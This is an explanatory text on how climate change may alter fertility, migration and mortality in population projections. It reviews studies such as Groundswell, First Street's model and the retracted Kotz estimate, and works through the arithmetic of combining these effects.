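Parents who lose a child may have another, and births can also rise among families who haven't lost one. Jenna Nobles, Elizabeth Frankenberg and Duncan Thomas found that after the 2004 tsunami in Indonesia, fertility rose for several years in the places where many people had died. Mothers who had lost children were more likely to have another, but they accounted for only about 13% of the increase. Women who had no children before the disaster also started families sooner in the communities with the most deaths. A tsunami is not a climate event, and a slow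 rise in child deaths may not produce such a strong response.

Replacement births usually fall far short of the number of child deaths. If parents have 400 more children for every 1,000 who die, the fertility rate rises but the country still has 600 fewer children. Counting only the deaths in a projection exaggerates the loss, while counting only the replacement births would make climate change appear to increase the population.

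Climate change could also affect births through schooling, though more slowly. Women with more education tend to marry later and have fewer children, so if drought or heat pushes girls out of school, fertility may be higher 10 or 20 years later. In 2019 Heather Randell and Clark Gray compared children's schooling with the climate of their early years in 29 tropical countries. In South-East Asia, children who had experienced unusually hot conditions completed about 1.5 fewer years of school than those who had experienced average ones. Birth rates in IIASA's projections already depend on schooling, so the projections could include this effect by assuming that education expands more slowly. Adjusting the birth rates separately for the same loss of schooling would count the effect twice.

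In richer countries, researchers have paid more attention to worry about climate change. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. Hesitation in a survey is weak evidence about births, partly because many respondents were teenagers. A 2024 British study that followed people over time found that those with no interest in living in a climate-friendly way were about 60% more likely to have a child than those most committed to it. But committed environmentalists may differ in other ways that reduce births, such as religion or career plans, and they are a small part of the population. If 5% of women had no children because of worry, and would otherwise have had two, fertility would fall by 0.1 children per woman, about five times as much as in the example of heat and conceptions.

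### Postponed births and smaller families

Most of these studies measure births over months or a few years, but the long-run population depends on how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. If a drought cuts a country's births by 10% for one year and the couples who waited have their children the next year, the population twenty years later is almost the same as it would have been. But if women in each generation have 1.8 children on average instead of 2.0, the next generation is 10% smaller than it would have been, and the one after that is 19% smaller.

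A long series of postponements can look like a fall in family size. Because it uses current birth rates, the total fertility rate drops while women are delaying births, even if they later have as many children as before. In 1998 John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a simple correction:

observed fertility = fertility without the delay × (1 − yearly rise in the average age at birth)

If women would have two children each but the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years every year, the observed fertility rate is 2.0 × 0.9, or 1.8. It returns to 2.0 when the average age stops rising. A demographer who saw births fall during a decade of worsening heat and projected 1.8 for the next century would treat a temporary effect as permanent. But some postponed births never happen, because couples separate or become less fertile, so the rate may not recover fully.

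The last column of the table gives the likely lasting effect of each channel. Most of its entries are judgements, because few studies follow women to the end of their childbearing years.

| Channel | First effect on births | Likely effect on completed family size |
|---|---|---|
| Hot days reduce conceptions | Fall, then a partial rebound | Small fall |
| Couples postpone births after a crop failure | Fall | Little change if they catch up |
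| Drought changes the age at marriage | Rise in sub-Saharan Africa, fall in India | Same direction, but weaker where couples use contraception |
| Parents replace children who die | Rise | Rise in births, but fewer surviving children |
| Girls leave school earlier | Rise after a delay | Rise |
| More people work in tropical farming | Rise | Rise, if the move is permanent |
| People worry about the future | Fall | Fall of unknown size |

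Most of the likely effects in a rich country would lower fertility, while the longer-lasting effects in a poor farming country would raise it. No study gives a reliable estimate of the total effect in either. A reasonable test is to run the projection with completed family size 0.1 children higher and 0.1 lower than in the version that ignores climate change, phasing in the difference over several decades as the climate warms. The 0.1 figure is arbitrary, but it is large compared with the measured effect of heat on conceptions and small compared with the disagreement among demographers about where fertility will settle.

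## Estimating the effects on migration

Migration cancels out in the world total, because everyone who leaves one country arrives in another. It changes the total only indirectly, for example when people move from a country with high fertility to one with low fertility and have fewer children there. But if a net 5 people per thousand leave a country each year, its population after 75 years is about 31% smaller than it would otherwise have been (0.995⁷⁵ ≈ 0.69). The loss is larger if most of those who leave are young adults, because their future children will be born elsewhere.

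Most people who move because of climate stay in their own country. A farmer whose land dries out can usually move to the nearest city without needing a visa or a new language, and return for the next harvest. The World Bank's *Internal Climate Migration in the Middle East and North Africa* (2021) refers to a consensus that far more people will migrate within countries than between them. The Migration Policy Institute's *Climate Migration 101* adds that most displacement is temporary, and that no international legal framework protects people forced to move by climate. A drought can therefore greatly reduce a district's population without changing the national total.

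### Regressions on past flows

The most direct way to estimate climate's effect on migration is to study what people did after past droughts. In 2010 Shuaizhang Feng, Alan Krueger and Michael Oppenheimer compared emigration from Mexican states with changes in the states' maize and wheat yields between 1995 and 2005. They estimated that a 10% fall in yields led an additional 2% of the population to leave for the United States. They applied that ratio to projected harvests and expected 1.4 to 6.7 million more adults to emigrate by about 2080. Articles about the study, such as one from the Pulitzer Center, often quote only the upper figure.

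The projection assumes that Mexicans in 2080 will respond to bad harvests as they did around 2000. But by about 2010, net migration from Mexico to the United States had fallen to roughly zero. The US economy had been in recession, border enforcement had increased and Mexican families had become smaller.

*Weather deviations linked to undocumented migration and return* examines migration in both directions between Mexico and the United States. In Mexican farming communities, more people left without documents after very dry weather, and fewer returned after unusually dry or wet weather. The study found no statistically significant relationship in the least agricultural communities, which suggests that weather affects migration mainly through harvests. Returns matter to demographers because one fewer return raises net emigration by as much as one more departure.

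The broadest evidence concerns moves within countries. *Drought and aridity influence internal migration worldwide* (Hoffmann, Abel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether more people left a region when it suffered drought or became more arid. It uses census data from 72 countries between 1960 and 2016, covering 107,840 migration flows between regions of the same country. The flows come from census questions about where people lived some years earlier.

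More people did leave, especially from places that were already dry. According to the Austrian climate research network CCCA, the effect was strongest in rural areas that depend on farming, and many of the migrants went to cities. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that people tended to leave poorer regions for wealthier ones within a country, but that the overall effect of climate was stronger in richer countries. This may be because poor people have as much reason to leave but less money to move.

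As with marriages, a percentage effect from such a study is relative to the number of moves that would happen anyway. If 2,000 of a district's 100,000 residents normally leave over five years and drought raises that number by 10%, the drought accounts for 200 additional departures.

### Gravity models

A gravity model estimates the flow between two places from their size and the distance between them, by analogy with the pull between two planets. Most versions add income. Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey (2020), in *Effect of border policy on exposure and vulnerability to climate change*, fitted one to 73,397 records of migration between pairs of countries. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

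flow from A to B = constant × (population of A)^0.69 × (population of B)^0.69 × (income per person in A)^0.42 × (income per person in B)^0.83 ÷ distance^1.30

Doubling the distance between two countries cuts migration between them by 59%, and a common official language makes it 5.7 times as large. Doubling income in the destination raises migration by 78%. Doubling income in the country of origin also raises it, by 34%, since people need money to travel. With a different set of migration data, however, the last figure is only 7%. This uncertainty matters for climate studies. If warming makes a poor country 10% poorer than it would have been, emigration falls by about 4% using the first dataset and 1% using the other.

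Benveniste and colleagues put the equation into a model of the world economy and ran it with and without damage from climate change. Climate change increased international migration in 2100 by 0.3% to 1.1%. In their medium scenario, that was about 75,000 additional migrants worldwide.

In 2022 a team led by Robert Beyer showed that gravity models reproduce which pairs of countries exchange many migrants, but not how those flows change over time, which a long-run projection needs to predict. Researchers commonly fit the models to differences between countries and then use them to project one country's future. This assumes that changes within a country over time affect migration in the same way as differences between countries do.

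### Agent-based models

An agent-based model simulates many individual people or households, each following rules for deciding whether to move. For example, a farmer might leave after two failed harvests if the family has enough savings for the fare and knows someone in the city. Each departure gives the neighbours a contact there, so migration can stay low for years and then rise quickly. A regression that applies a fixed effect to every drought can't produce such a surge.

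In 2011 a team led by Dominic Kniveton used an agent-based model to simulate migration in Burkina Faso. A drier climate combined with more inclusive and connected government produced the most migration, so the effect of a drier climate depended on political conditions.

The rules in an agent-based model need detailed local evidence. *Compound impacts from droughts and structural vulnerability on human mobility* includes such a model for Nepal, based on a long-running survey that records the crops and moves of households in the Chitwan valley. Few places have such a survey, and rules that suit Chitwan may not suit the Sahel. *Opportunities and Challenges for Investigating the Environment-Migration Nexus* points out that researchers have a limited understanding of what drives migration. Modellers therefore still have to guess many of the rules, and realistic-looking households can hide this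 problem.

### When hardship prevents people from moving

Climate change can give people a reason to emigrate, but it can also take away the money they need to do so. A 2022 study led by Benveniste, *Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility*, tried to measure the second effect. The team divided the population of each of 16 world regions into five income groups, modelled how income affects each group's emigration, and again compared a world with climate damage to one without it.

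In the medium scenario, emigration by the poorest fifth was more than 10% lower in 2100 because of climate change. It was up to 35% lower in the most pessimistic case, which included catastrophic economic damage, defined as a loss of half the world's economic output at 6°C of warming.

These percentages apply to small flows, because very poor people rarely emigrate. Wu (2022), in *Climate change will make it harder for world's poorest to migrate*, reports that climate change would prevent about 40,000 of the poorest people in sub-Saharan Africa from emigrating in the last decade of the century. The UN projects more than 3 billion people there by then, so this would make no visible difference to the region's population. It matters more to the families, who would lose the money that emigrants send home. Stanford's *4 key facts about climate change and human migration* gives the example of farmers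 in Nepal, who often send a relative to work abroad as insurance against bad harvests. If a drought comes before they can pay for the journey, they lose the crop and also the chance to send someone abroad.

*Climate Vulnerability and Human Migration in Global Perspective* finds that the countries most vulnerable to climate change don't have especially high emigration. Low emigration from a badly affected area therefore isn't evidence that its residents are coping.

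Whether climate damage raises or lowers emigration may depend on how rich a country is when the damage happens. Across countries, emigration tends to rise with income up to a middle level because more people can afford to leave, then fall because fewer want to. Economists call this pattern the migration hump. *Climate change and international migration* applies it to SSP5, in which every country is rich enough to be past the peak. In that scenario, climate damage moves most countries back towards the peak and so increases emigration. In countries too poor to have reached the peak, the same damage would reduce emigration.

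But the hump comes from comparing different countries at one time, and David Benček and Claas Schneiderheinze found that emigration from individual poor countries to rich ones falls as their incomes grow. *Climate change and international migration* also got a very different pattern when it changed its assumption about how emigration responds to income. A demographer should therefore test both higher and lower emigration from poor countries, and shouldn't apply an effect estimated for SSP5 to SSP3.

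### Displacements, permanent moves and net redistribution

Published figures for climate migration measure at least three different things: displacements, permanent departures and net population change. Suppose a coastal district has 100,000 residents. A cyclone forces 60,000 of them from their homes in May, and another does the same in November. Relief agencies record 120,000 displacements, more than the district's population. A year later, all but 3,000 residents have returned, and 1,000 newcomers have arrived to work on rebuilding. The district has had 3,000 permanent departures, and its population has fallen by 2,000.

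The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre in Geneva counted 32.6 million displacements by disasters in 2022. Only 8.7 million people were still displaced by disasters at the end of the year, including some displaced in earlier years. Adding up the yearly totals to 2050 would give a number close to a billion, but most of those displacements would be of people who later went home, some of them several times. Eco-Business' *Leaving home* notes that the data also exclude anyone who crosses a border or who leaves because farmland gradually becomes less productive.

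A cohort-component projection of the invented district needs the net loss of 2,000, split by age.

### Groundswell and the First Street model

The best-known projection of climate migration is the World Bank's Groundswell, published in 2018 and 2021. The 2021 edition projected that between 44 and 216 million people would have moved within their countries by 2050, in six mostly poorer regions. The upper figure is the high end of a pessimistic scenario that combines unequal development with the very high emissions of RCP8.5. It is about 3% of those regions' projected population and includes up to 86 million people in sub-Saharan Africa.

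Groundswell estimates migration with a gravity model of population, in which each cell of a grid attracts people according to how many live nearby. The researchers ran the model with and without the effects of climate on water and crops, and took the difference between the two maps as migration, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University site. Because the model doesn't simulate individual journeys, the estimate counts only net movement between cells and leaves out people who return, swap places or move within a cell. The model also leaves out storms and other sudden disasters, because the World Bank wanted to study gradual change.

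People who quote Groundswell often drop these conditions. Martin Rodriguez (2026), in *This Warming Planet Should Learn How to Talk About Migration*, writes that climate change could displace more than 200 million people by 2050. If the number comes from Groundswell, as seems likely, Rodriguez has presented the upper end of a range for six regions as a global figure. Alex de Sherbinin, one of the Groundswell researchers, says in the National Academies' *Climate Change and Human Migration* (2024) that such models help to identify hotspots but are often overly deterministic.

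A newer global model reaches a similar total in a different way. Hirsch, Medgyesi and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Multi-Hazard Framework for Projecting Climate Migration Flows to 2100*, describe a model from First Street, an American climate risk company. They divided the world into cells 12.5 kilometres wide. Within each country, they matched cells that were heavily exposed to a hazard, such as flooding, drought or strong wind, with similar cells that were not, and compared their population growth from 2000 to 2020. They then applied the differences to the SSP populations:

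people leaving a cell = population × sum of (intensity of each hazard × its effect on population growth)

The model moves these people to nearby cells that are richer, more densely populated and safer, without changing the world total. Under SSP2 with moderate emissions, it moves 199.5 million people by 2055.

First Street's estimate is close to Groundswell's 216 million only by coincidence, because wind accounts for 156.8 million of First Street's migrants and Groundswell doesn't include wind. The published equation also multiplies by the full intensity of each hazard rather than the change in it, so places with strong winds today would lose people even if the climate stayed the same. Hirsch and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as the effect of growing climate risk.

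The data are another weakness. Population growth depends on births and deaths as well as migration, as Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge, so a hazard that coincides with low birth rates may look as if it drives people away. The population grid they used also extrapolates its 2020 values from censuses taken around 2010, so part of the change they measured is a projection of earlier trends.

The model's net flows between countries are much smaller than its total migration. Pakistan and India gain the most by 2055, 6.1 million people each (about 0.4% of India's population), followed by Egypt with 4.2 million. The Philippines loses more than 5 million. The United States gains 2.3 million by 2055 but has lost 1.6 million by 2100. Hirsch and colleagues explain the pattern partly by shared language and culture, although their formula for a destination's appeal contains only income, density, climate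 risk and the same measures for neighbouring cells. Pakistan's large gain is hard to believe, given its projected rise in heat deaths and shortage of water.

Even so, the largest gains in the results are in South Asia and North Africa, and the results don't show a mass movement from poor countries to rich ones. Boas and colleagues dispute the claim that such a movement towards the Global North is inevitable.

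First Street's figures for the United States are far higher than those from its global model. Frank (2025), in *Millions of Americans to flee climate dangers in 2025*, reports that the company expected more than 5 million people to leave affected areas that year and nearly 15% of the population, or about 50 million people, to relocate within 30 years. The 30-year figure can be consistent with a net national gain of 2.3 million because it counts moves within the country. The two forecasts are harder to reconcile with each other, since 50 million over 30 years averages only 1.7 million a year. Both are also well above the company's estimate for the past. According to CBS News' *About 3 million Americans are already "climate migrants," analysis finds*, First Street attributed 3.2 million moves to flood risk from 2000 to 2020.

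| Estimate | People | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement Monitoring Centre, 2022 | 32.6 million | Displacements by disasters within countries in one year, including repeated ones |
| Groundswell, by 2050 | 44–216 million | Net redistribution within countries in six regions, from gradual change |
| Hirsch and colleagues, by 2055 | 199.5 million | People leaving grid cells worldwide because of six kinds of hazard |
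| Hirsch and colleagues, India by 2055 | 6.1 million | Net gain from climate migration |
| Benveniste and colleagues, in 2100 | 75,000 | Additional migration between world regions |

### Who moves and who stays

The age of migrants matters as much as their number. Suppose a coastal town has 1,000 residents in each of four age groups, and some residents leave because of floods.

| Age group | Before | Share leaving | After |
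|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |
| 20–39 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 40–59 | 1,000 | 20% | 800 |
| 60–79 | 1,000 | 5% | 950 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 2,850 |

The population falls by 29%, but births fall by half because half the people of childbearing age have left. The share aged 60 and over rises from 25% to 33%. A projection that removed 29% of every age group would have the right total for that year but too many births in every later year.

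The demographer Mathew Hauer has studied this effect for sea-level rise in the United States. His earlier work projected that millions of people would slowly move from the coasts to inland southern cities such as Atlanta and Dallas by 2100, according to Hakai Magazine's *Climate Migration Is for the Young*. *Climate migration amplifies demographic change and population aging* (2024), by Hauer, Sunshine Jacobs and Scott Kulp, also accounted for births, deaths and ageing. It combined maps of sea-level rise with the US tax authority's records of moves between counties.

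ECO Magazine's *Coastal Populations Set to Age Sharply in the Face of Climate Migration* reports that the median age in some coastal communities could rise by as much as 10 years by 2100. Sea-level rise also affects migration indirectly, because fewer people move to a county that is losing residents and a growing city attracts more newcomers. These indirect effects could produce 5.3 to 18 times as many migrants as the sea displaces directly. The multiplier depends on cities continuing to attract people as they grow, so it would be smaller if, for example, housing in Atlanta became too expensive.

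Grist's *Climate migration will leave the elderly behind* reports that the model doesn't allow for sea walls and other adaptation, and can't track people who move to higher ground in the same county. Both limitations would make the projected losses too large. Ageing could make them too small. ProPublica notes that retired residents usually pay less in local taxes, so a town that loses its young people has less money for schools and flood protection, and more people may leave as a result.

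Demographers shouldn't use one age pattern of climate migration for every country and hazard. In Hoffmann's 72 countries, working-age people responded most strongly to drought in poorer countries, and older people in richer ones. CarbonCopy's *Rising drought and aridity leading to higher internal migration globally* reports a possible explanation, that people retire to places with a better climate. This is consistent with Hauer's result, since retired people may leave a region as it becomes drier but refuse to leave a house near the sea. *Staying put amidst the changing climate* reports that in Nepal, younger people leave and older relatives stay behind, as in Hauer's model.

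Hauer's projected coastal losses also have to be compared with the growth expected without climate change. Wear and Prestemon (2019), in *Spatiotemporal downscaling of global population and income scenarios for the United States*, projected county populations from income and past growth, without including any effect of climate. Most of the projected growth was around a few centres, especially in the south-east and west. A county in Florida could therefore lose many residents because of sea-level rise and still have more people in 2060 than today.

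### The record of climate refugee predictions

In the 1990s the British environmentalist Norman Myers estimated that there were already 25 million environmental refugees and that the number could double by 2010. He also predicted about 200 million by the middle of the 21st century. The economist Nicholas Stern repeated this figure in a 2006 review for the British government, and the charity Christian Aid raised it to 250 million in 2007.

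Myers reached the total by adding up the people projected to live in threatened places in 2050, so population growth raised the estimated number of refugees. A 2005 paper lists 162 million people at risk from rising seas and coastal floods (73 million in China, 26 million in Bangladesh, 20 million in India, 12 million in Egypt and 31 million elsewhere) and another 50 million at risk from drought. The calculation counted everyone exposed as a refugee, with no allowance for sea walls, new crops or people's wish to stay.

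The prediction for 2010 is the only one whose date has passed. The UN Environment Programme had posted a map online showing where 50 million climate refugees would come from by that year. It took the map down in 2011, after journalists pointed out that censuses showed growing populations in several of the places marked, including the Bahamas and the Solomon Islands. People may still have left those places because of the climate, but there was no sign of movement on the predicted scale. Nobody can say exactly how wrong the figure was, because no agency had counted environmental refugees. The UN's migration agency, IOM (2023), says that several widely circulated predictions from the period either failed to come true or drew criticism as alarmist and unscientific.

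Most people displaced by disasters return, so the tens of millions of such displacements each year do not vindicate Myers. Myers's method is still used. In 2020 the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, warned that 1.2 billion people could be displaced by 2050, which was the total population of the 31 countries it considered unable to withstand ecological threats.

### The state of the models in 2026

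*Bridging the Gap Between Climate Mobility Modeling and Policy Action*, a Carnegie Endowment review by Ober, Ramos and colleagues (2026), examines 37 models that project movement over years or decades. Besides the three types described above, these models include computable general equilibrium models, which simulate a whole economy and let workers move in response to wages and prices.

The models' coverage is very uneven. Eleven of the 37 deal only with Bangladesh or the United States, 17 cover only migration within countries, and about a quarter treat sea-level rise as the main or only hazard. Someone projecting the population of Niger or Bolivia will probably have to rely on a global model. Migration records are patchy or missing in many of the places most vulnerable to climate change, so global models have little evidence to draw on in places where demographers particularly need them.

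Ober and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who might use such projections, including national officials, city planners and donors. They knew the figures from the World Bank, ProPublica and First Street better than anything in scientific journals. Projections often reach these users without the assumptions behind them. Global estimates still range from tens of millions to more than a billion people. Much of that range arises because the estimates count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

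### Why border policy can outweigh climate

A government can change the number of immigrants within months by changing who may enter. US agents caught about 2 million people crossing from Mexico in the year to September 2023 and fewer than 250,000 in the year to September 2025, largely because both countries had tightened their controls. By comparison, Feng's upper projection of 6.7 million additional emigrants by 2080 averages roughly 100,000 a year.

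Benveniste and colleagues compared the effects of climate change and border policy on migration in one model. They ran it with today's borders, more open borders, all borders closed, and borders closed only between richer and poorer regions. Climate change never altered world migration by more than 1.1%, while closing all borders eliminated it. When only the borders between richer and poorer regions were closed, small island states and South America went from losing migrants to gaining them, and Canada went from gaining migrants to losing them.

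In the model, most migrants from developing regions move to richer regions, where climate change also does less economic damage. Restricting migration therefore keeps more people in the places where heat and crop failure do the most harm, so a projection with closed borders may need higher death rates as well as lower emigration.

Projections for Tuvalu depend heavily on one migration agreement. A treaty that took effect in 2024 lets up to 280 Tuvaluans, nearly 3% of the population, settle in Australia each year. More than 8,000 people, most of the population, registered for the first ballot in 2025. A future Australian government could double the quota or abolish it, and either decision would change Tuvalu's population over the next 20 years more than sea-level rise is likely to.

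The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists unforeseen shifts in border governance among the main obstacles to forecasting climate migration. Demographers cannot predict the immigration laws of 2080, but they can state which laws a projection assumes. The SSPs already do this in outline, with little international migration in SSP3 and much more in SSP5. *Impact of climate-induced human migration on dengue exposure risk in Africa* uses projections in which African climate migrants mostly stay within their own countries under SSP3, while more of them can afford to cross a border under SSP1 with the same emissions. Climate effects should therefore be expressed as a percentage change in the migration that the chosen SSP assumes, because adding a fixed number of climate migrants to SSP3 would send people across borders that are assumed to be closed.

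## Combining the effects in one projection

A demographer who has estimated how climate changes deaths, births and migration still has to put the estimates into one calculation. The arithmetic is easy. Most mistakes come from joining results that different researchers produced for different purposes, with different starting years, age groups and assumptions about income. The procedure has six steps:

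1. Choose a baseline projection that gives rates of birth, death and migration by age, not just totals.
2. Work out how much of the effect of warming the baseline already includes, and leave that part out of the new estimates.
3. Change the rates for each age group and place, year by year.
4. Run the cohort-component calculation with the new rates.
5. Repeat the run for many combinations of climate and human response.
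6. Report the difference from the baseline, with a range.

### From the baseline to the result

The UN's projection is the natural baseline for anyone who wants probabilities up to 2100. An SSP is better when the estimates of hunger or heat deaths depend on income, because it comes with matching projections of income and schooling. IIASA's new figures extend four of the SSPs to 2300 for 200 countries and territories.

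To avoid counting past warming again, the demographer has to measure the new effect from the climate that the baseline already reflects:

change in death rate = (risk in the projected climate ÷ risk in the climate the baseline reflects) − 1

If further warming would raise a country's death rate by 6% and the trend in the baseline already includes 3%, only the other 3% should be added. Nobody can tell from the baseline alone how much it includes, so it is sensible to run the projection with and without that deduction. IHME's later forecasts already include deaths from heat and cold, so the new estimate should replace their existing temperature term.

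The changes then go into the rates for each age. For deaths:

share surviving = 1 − (share dying in the baseline × relative risk)

A relative risk of 1.05 means that warming raises the death rate at that age by 5%. Births need a similar multiplier for each age of mother, and the projection has to add postponed births back in later years. *Towards climate-sensitive population projections* recommends also dividing people by schooling, household and urban or rural residence. That makes sense where a study has measured different responses, for example among farmers and city dwellers, but otherwise the extra categories only add assumptions.

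Migration needs the most bookkeeping. The model has to add everyone who leaves one country to the population of another, or its world total will be too low. Migrants also take on the death risks of the place they move to, so the model shouldn't count a person who has left the Sahel among those exposed to its heat.

In the repeated runs, each fertility path should appear twice, once with climate effects and once without. If the demographer compares two separate sets of random paths, a chance difference in fertility can easily hide a climate effect of a few percent. All countries in a run should also share one simulated climate, because a warm decade or a failed monsoon affects many countries at once.

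### A worked example

Suppose that climate change adds 0.5 deaths, removes 0.3 births and adds 1.0 net departures per 1,000 people a year, for 75 years. The baseline's own growth drops out of the comparison, which leaves:

population ÷ baseline population = exp(−0.0018 × 75) = exp(−0.135) = 0.87

The country ends with 13% fewer people than in the baseline. Without the migration, the yearly loss is 0.8 per 1,000 and the country ends with about 6% fewer people than in the baseline, because exp(−0.06) is about 0.94.

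These rates describe a badly affected country. The additional deaths are close to the increase that Grover-Kopec and colleagues project for Pakistan in 2050, and far above their world average. The lost births are 2% of a birth rate of 15 per 1,000, as in the earlier example of 60 additional hot days. The full rates also apply from the first year. If they instead rose steadily from zero to those levels in year 75, the exponent would be half as large and the country's population would end at 0.93 of its baseline.

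The shortcut ignores age, which matters most for the deaths. In this calculation, the deaths alone reduce the population by 3.7%. That is about right if those who die are small children, but the loss is only 0.5% if they are old people who would have lived another ten years. The shortcut can therefore show the rough size of an effect, but it can't replace the age-by-age projection.

Now compare a lasting total fertility rate of 1.5 with one of 2.0. Each generation is 0.75 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and 75 years is about 2.5 generations:

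0.75^2.5 = 0.49

That is the ratio between the sizes of the later generations. The total population differs less because of momentum. Suppose that women have their children at 30, everyone lives to 85 and births were steady before fertility diverged. After 75 years, the two populations have equal numbers of people over 75, who were all born before the divergence. The population with lower fertility has 25% fewer people aged 45 to 75, 44% fewer aged 15 to 45 and 58% fewer children under 15. Its total is about 0.66 times that of the other population.

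| Change lasting 75 years | Population relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Climate effects on deaths and births | 0.94 |
| The same, with net emigration | 0.87 |
| All three effects, rising steadily from zero | 0.93 |
| Fertility of 1.5 instead of 2.0, with momentum | 0.66 |

With the same simplified ages, lowering fertility by 0.08 children per woman produces the 6% loss in the top row, and lowering it by 0.17 produces the 13% loss. Demographers disagree by much more than that. The UN's high and low scenarios set fertility half a child above and below the central one, and population in Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model peaks at 9 billion, 1.3 billion below the UN's peak.

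Anyone who wants a better estimate of the world total should therefore work on fertility first. But fertility and climate aren't entirely separate subjects. According to 红星新闻, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that recent falls in fertility are increasingly concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated people. Future fertility has therefore become harder to predict in many of the hot countries where climate effects are likely to be largest.

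In a single region, migration can have a larger effect than fertility. If a coastal district loses a net 10 people per 1,000 each year to migration, its population after 75 years is exp(−0.75) = 0.47 of its baseline, a bigger fall than the one from lower fertility. Climate can also account for most of the difference in population growth between two neighbouring districts with similar birth rates.

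An average also hides extreme outcomes. If climate reduced the population by 3% in nine runs out of ten and by 40% in the tenth, the average loss would be 6.7%. A planner would want to know about the tenth run, and a table of averages wouldn't show it.

### Errors and their direction

Counting the same warming twice overstates the climate effect. So does adding up the effects of overlapping channels, which is easy to do with income and hunger. Suppose a food model estimates 60 deaths a year from failed harvests, including deaths in farming families who lost their income, and an economic model estimates 50 deaths a year from lower national income. If 40 deaths are in both estimates, the total is 70, not 110.

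Estimates of deaths from heat and hunger can also overlap. A study of yearly death rates includes deaths that occurred because a hot year ruined the harvest, so some of them will be counted again in a separate hunger estimate. Studies of daily records mostly avoid this problem because they capture only deaths within days or weeks of the heat. But adding separate estimates can also give too low a total if each study leaves out how the effects worsen each other. For example, an undernourished child is more likely to die of an infection that spreads in warm weather.

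Treating linked risks as independent has little effect on the average but usually makes the range too narrow. In the worked example, suppose that the standard deviations are 0.3 for deaths, 0.2 for births and 0.6 for departures, all per 1,000 people a year. If the three are independent, their squares add:

√(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.7

If the effects all rise and fall together, their standard deviations add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.1. Two standard deviations either side of the central estimate then give a final population of 0.74 to 1.03 times the baseline, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 if the effects are independent. Only the wider range includes the possibility that climate change has no effect on the population or slightly increases it. But if people leave before a heatwave, more departures mean fewer deaths, so the combined range for deaths and departures is narrower than if the two were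 independent.

Extrapolating beyond observed temperatures can make the result too high or too low. Suppose a city's records show no additional deaths at 25°C and 10% more at 35°C, the hottest day so far. For a day at 39°C, a straight line gives 14% more deaths and a quadratic curve through the same two points gives about 20%. The true figure could be higher still if power cuts stop the air conditioning, or lower if the city has adapted by then. Researchers should state how much of a projection's result comes from temperatures outside the records, since that part depends mainly on the curve they chose.

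### The retraction of Kotz and colleagues' damage estimate

An error in an economic study can also affect a population projection, because many estimates of deaths, births and migration depend on income. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that related past changes in weather to regional economic growth. They projected that further climate change would lower world income by 19%, or $38 trillion a year, by the middle of the century. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

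Retraction Watch (2025) describes two published critiques of the study. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. The study had projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times similar earlier estimates, and without Uzbekistan the result was close to those estimates. Christof Schötz argued that the study understated its uncertainty, and that the results were not statistically significant once this was corrected. Part of the problem was that regional economies rise and fall together, so a thousand regions provide less information than a thousand independent observations would.

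The revised analysis changes the mid-century figures much less than criticism of the 2100 figure might suggest. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports a loss of 17% instead of 19%, or $32 trillion instead of $38 trillion, after corrections to the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999 and new controls for anomalous data. The uncertainty is also wider. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone, while Kotz and colleagues answered that the correlations weaken with distance. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction and that a new version would go to peer review.

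By then, EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* notes, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had just used the estimate to update its climate scenarios. A demographer could have used it too. In a country where income would otherwise grow by 2% a year, people would be 4.4 times as rich after 75 years. A 62% loss would leave them 1.7 times as rich, and a loss a third as large would leave them 3.5 times as rich. In a model where death rates fall with income, the choice between these two losses could matter more than the estimated effect of heat itself.

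The retraction is a reason to run two simple checks on any population model that uses such a study. Modelers can rerun the estimate with one country left out at a time, and they can replace the whole damage estimate with one from a different team. The retraction isn't evidence that economic damage is small.

### One-way and two-way models

In a one-way model, climate affects population or population affects climate, but not both. Climate models nearly always take population as given. input4MIPs' *Population density* describes the maps that modelling centres use in CMIP7, which show people per square kilometre each year up to 2300. The maps come from the SSPs and their extensions, and they stay the same however hot the simulated world becomes. The climate-sensitive projection described above is also one-way, but it takes climate as given and calculates population.

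A two-way model lets a change in population alter emissions, which then alter the later climate. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how strongly population affects warming. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, find that the effect is very small. They begin with a formula:

all future emissions = this year's emissions ÷ (d − g)

Here d is the yearly rate at which emissions per person fall, and g is the growth rate of the population. If d is 1.8% and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions add up to 1 ÷ (0.018 + 0.002), or 50 times this year's. That is about as much as humanity has emitted so far. If the population stopped shrinking immediately, future emissions would add up to 1 ÷ 0.018, or 56 times this year's. That is 11% more, but it would raise past and future emissions combined by only about 6%.

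The increase is small because an extra 0.2 percentage points of population growth takes 50 years to make the population 10% larger. By then, at the assumed rate of decline, each person emits less than half as much as today.

Budolfson and colleagues then compared two population paths using a version of DICE, the climate-economy model that Bressler also adapted. In the first, world population follows the UN's central projection to 2100 and then keeps shrinking. In the second, fertility immediately rises to at least replacement level in every country, and the population eventually settles at about 13.5 billion. The gap between the two does not exceed 10% until 2080, but it reaches about 6 billion people by 2200.

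| Emissions path | Warming in 2200, shrinking population | Warming in 2200, stable population |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 4.17°C | 4.25°C |
| Very little climate policy | 5.89°C | 6.36°C |

With strict climate policy, the difference is practically zero because net emissions end before the populations have diverged much. Under current policies, warming rises only from 4.25°C to 4.29°C if the additional people live mainly in high-emission countries.

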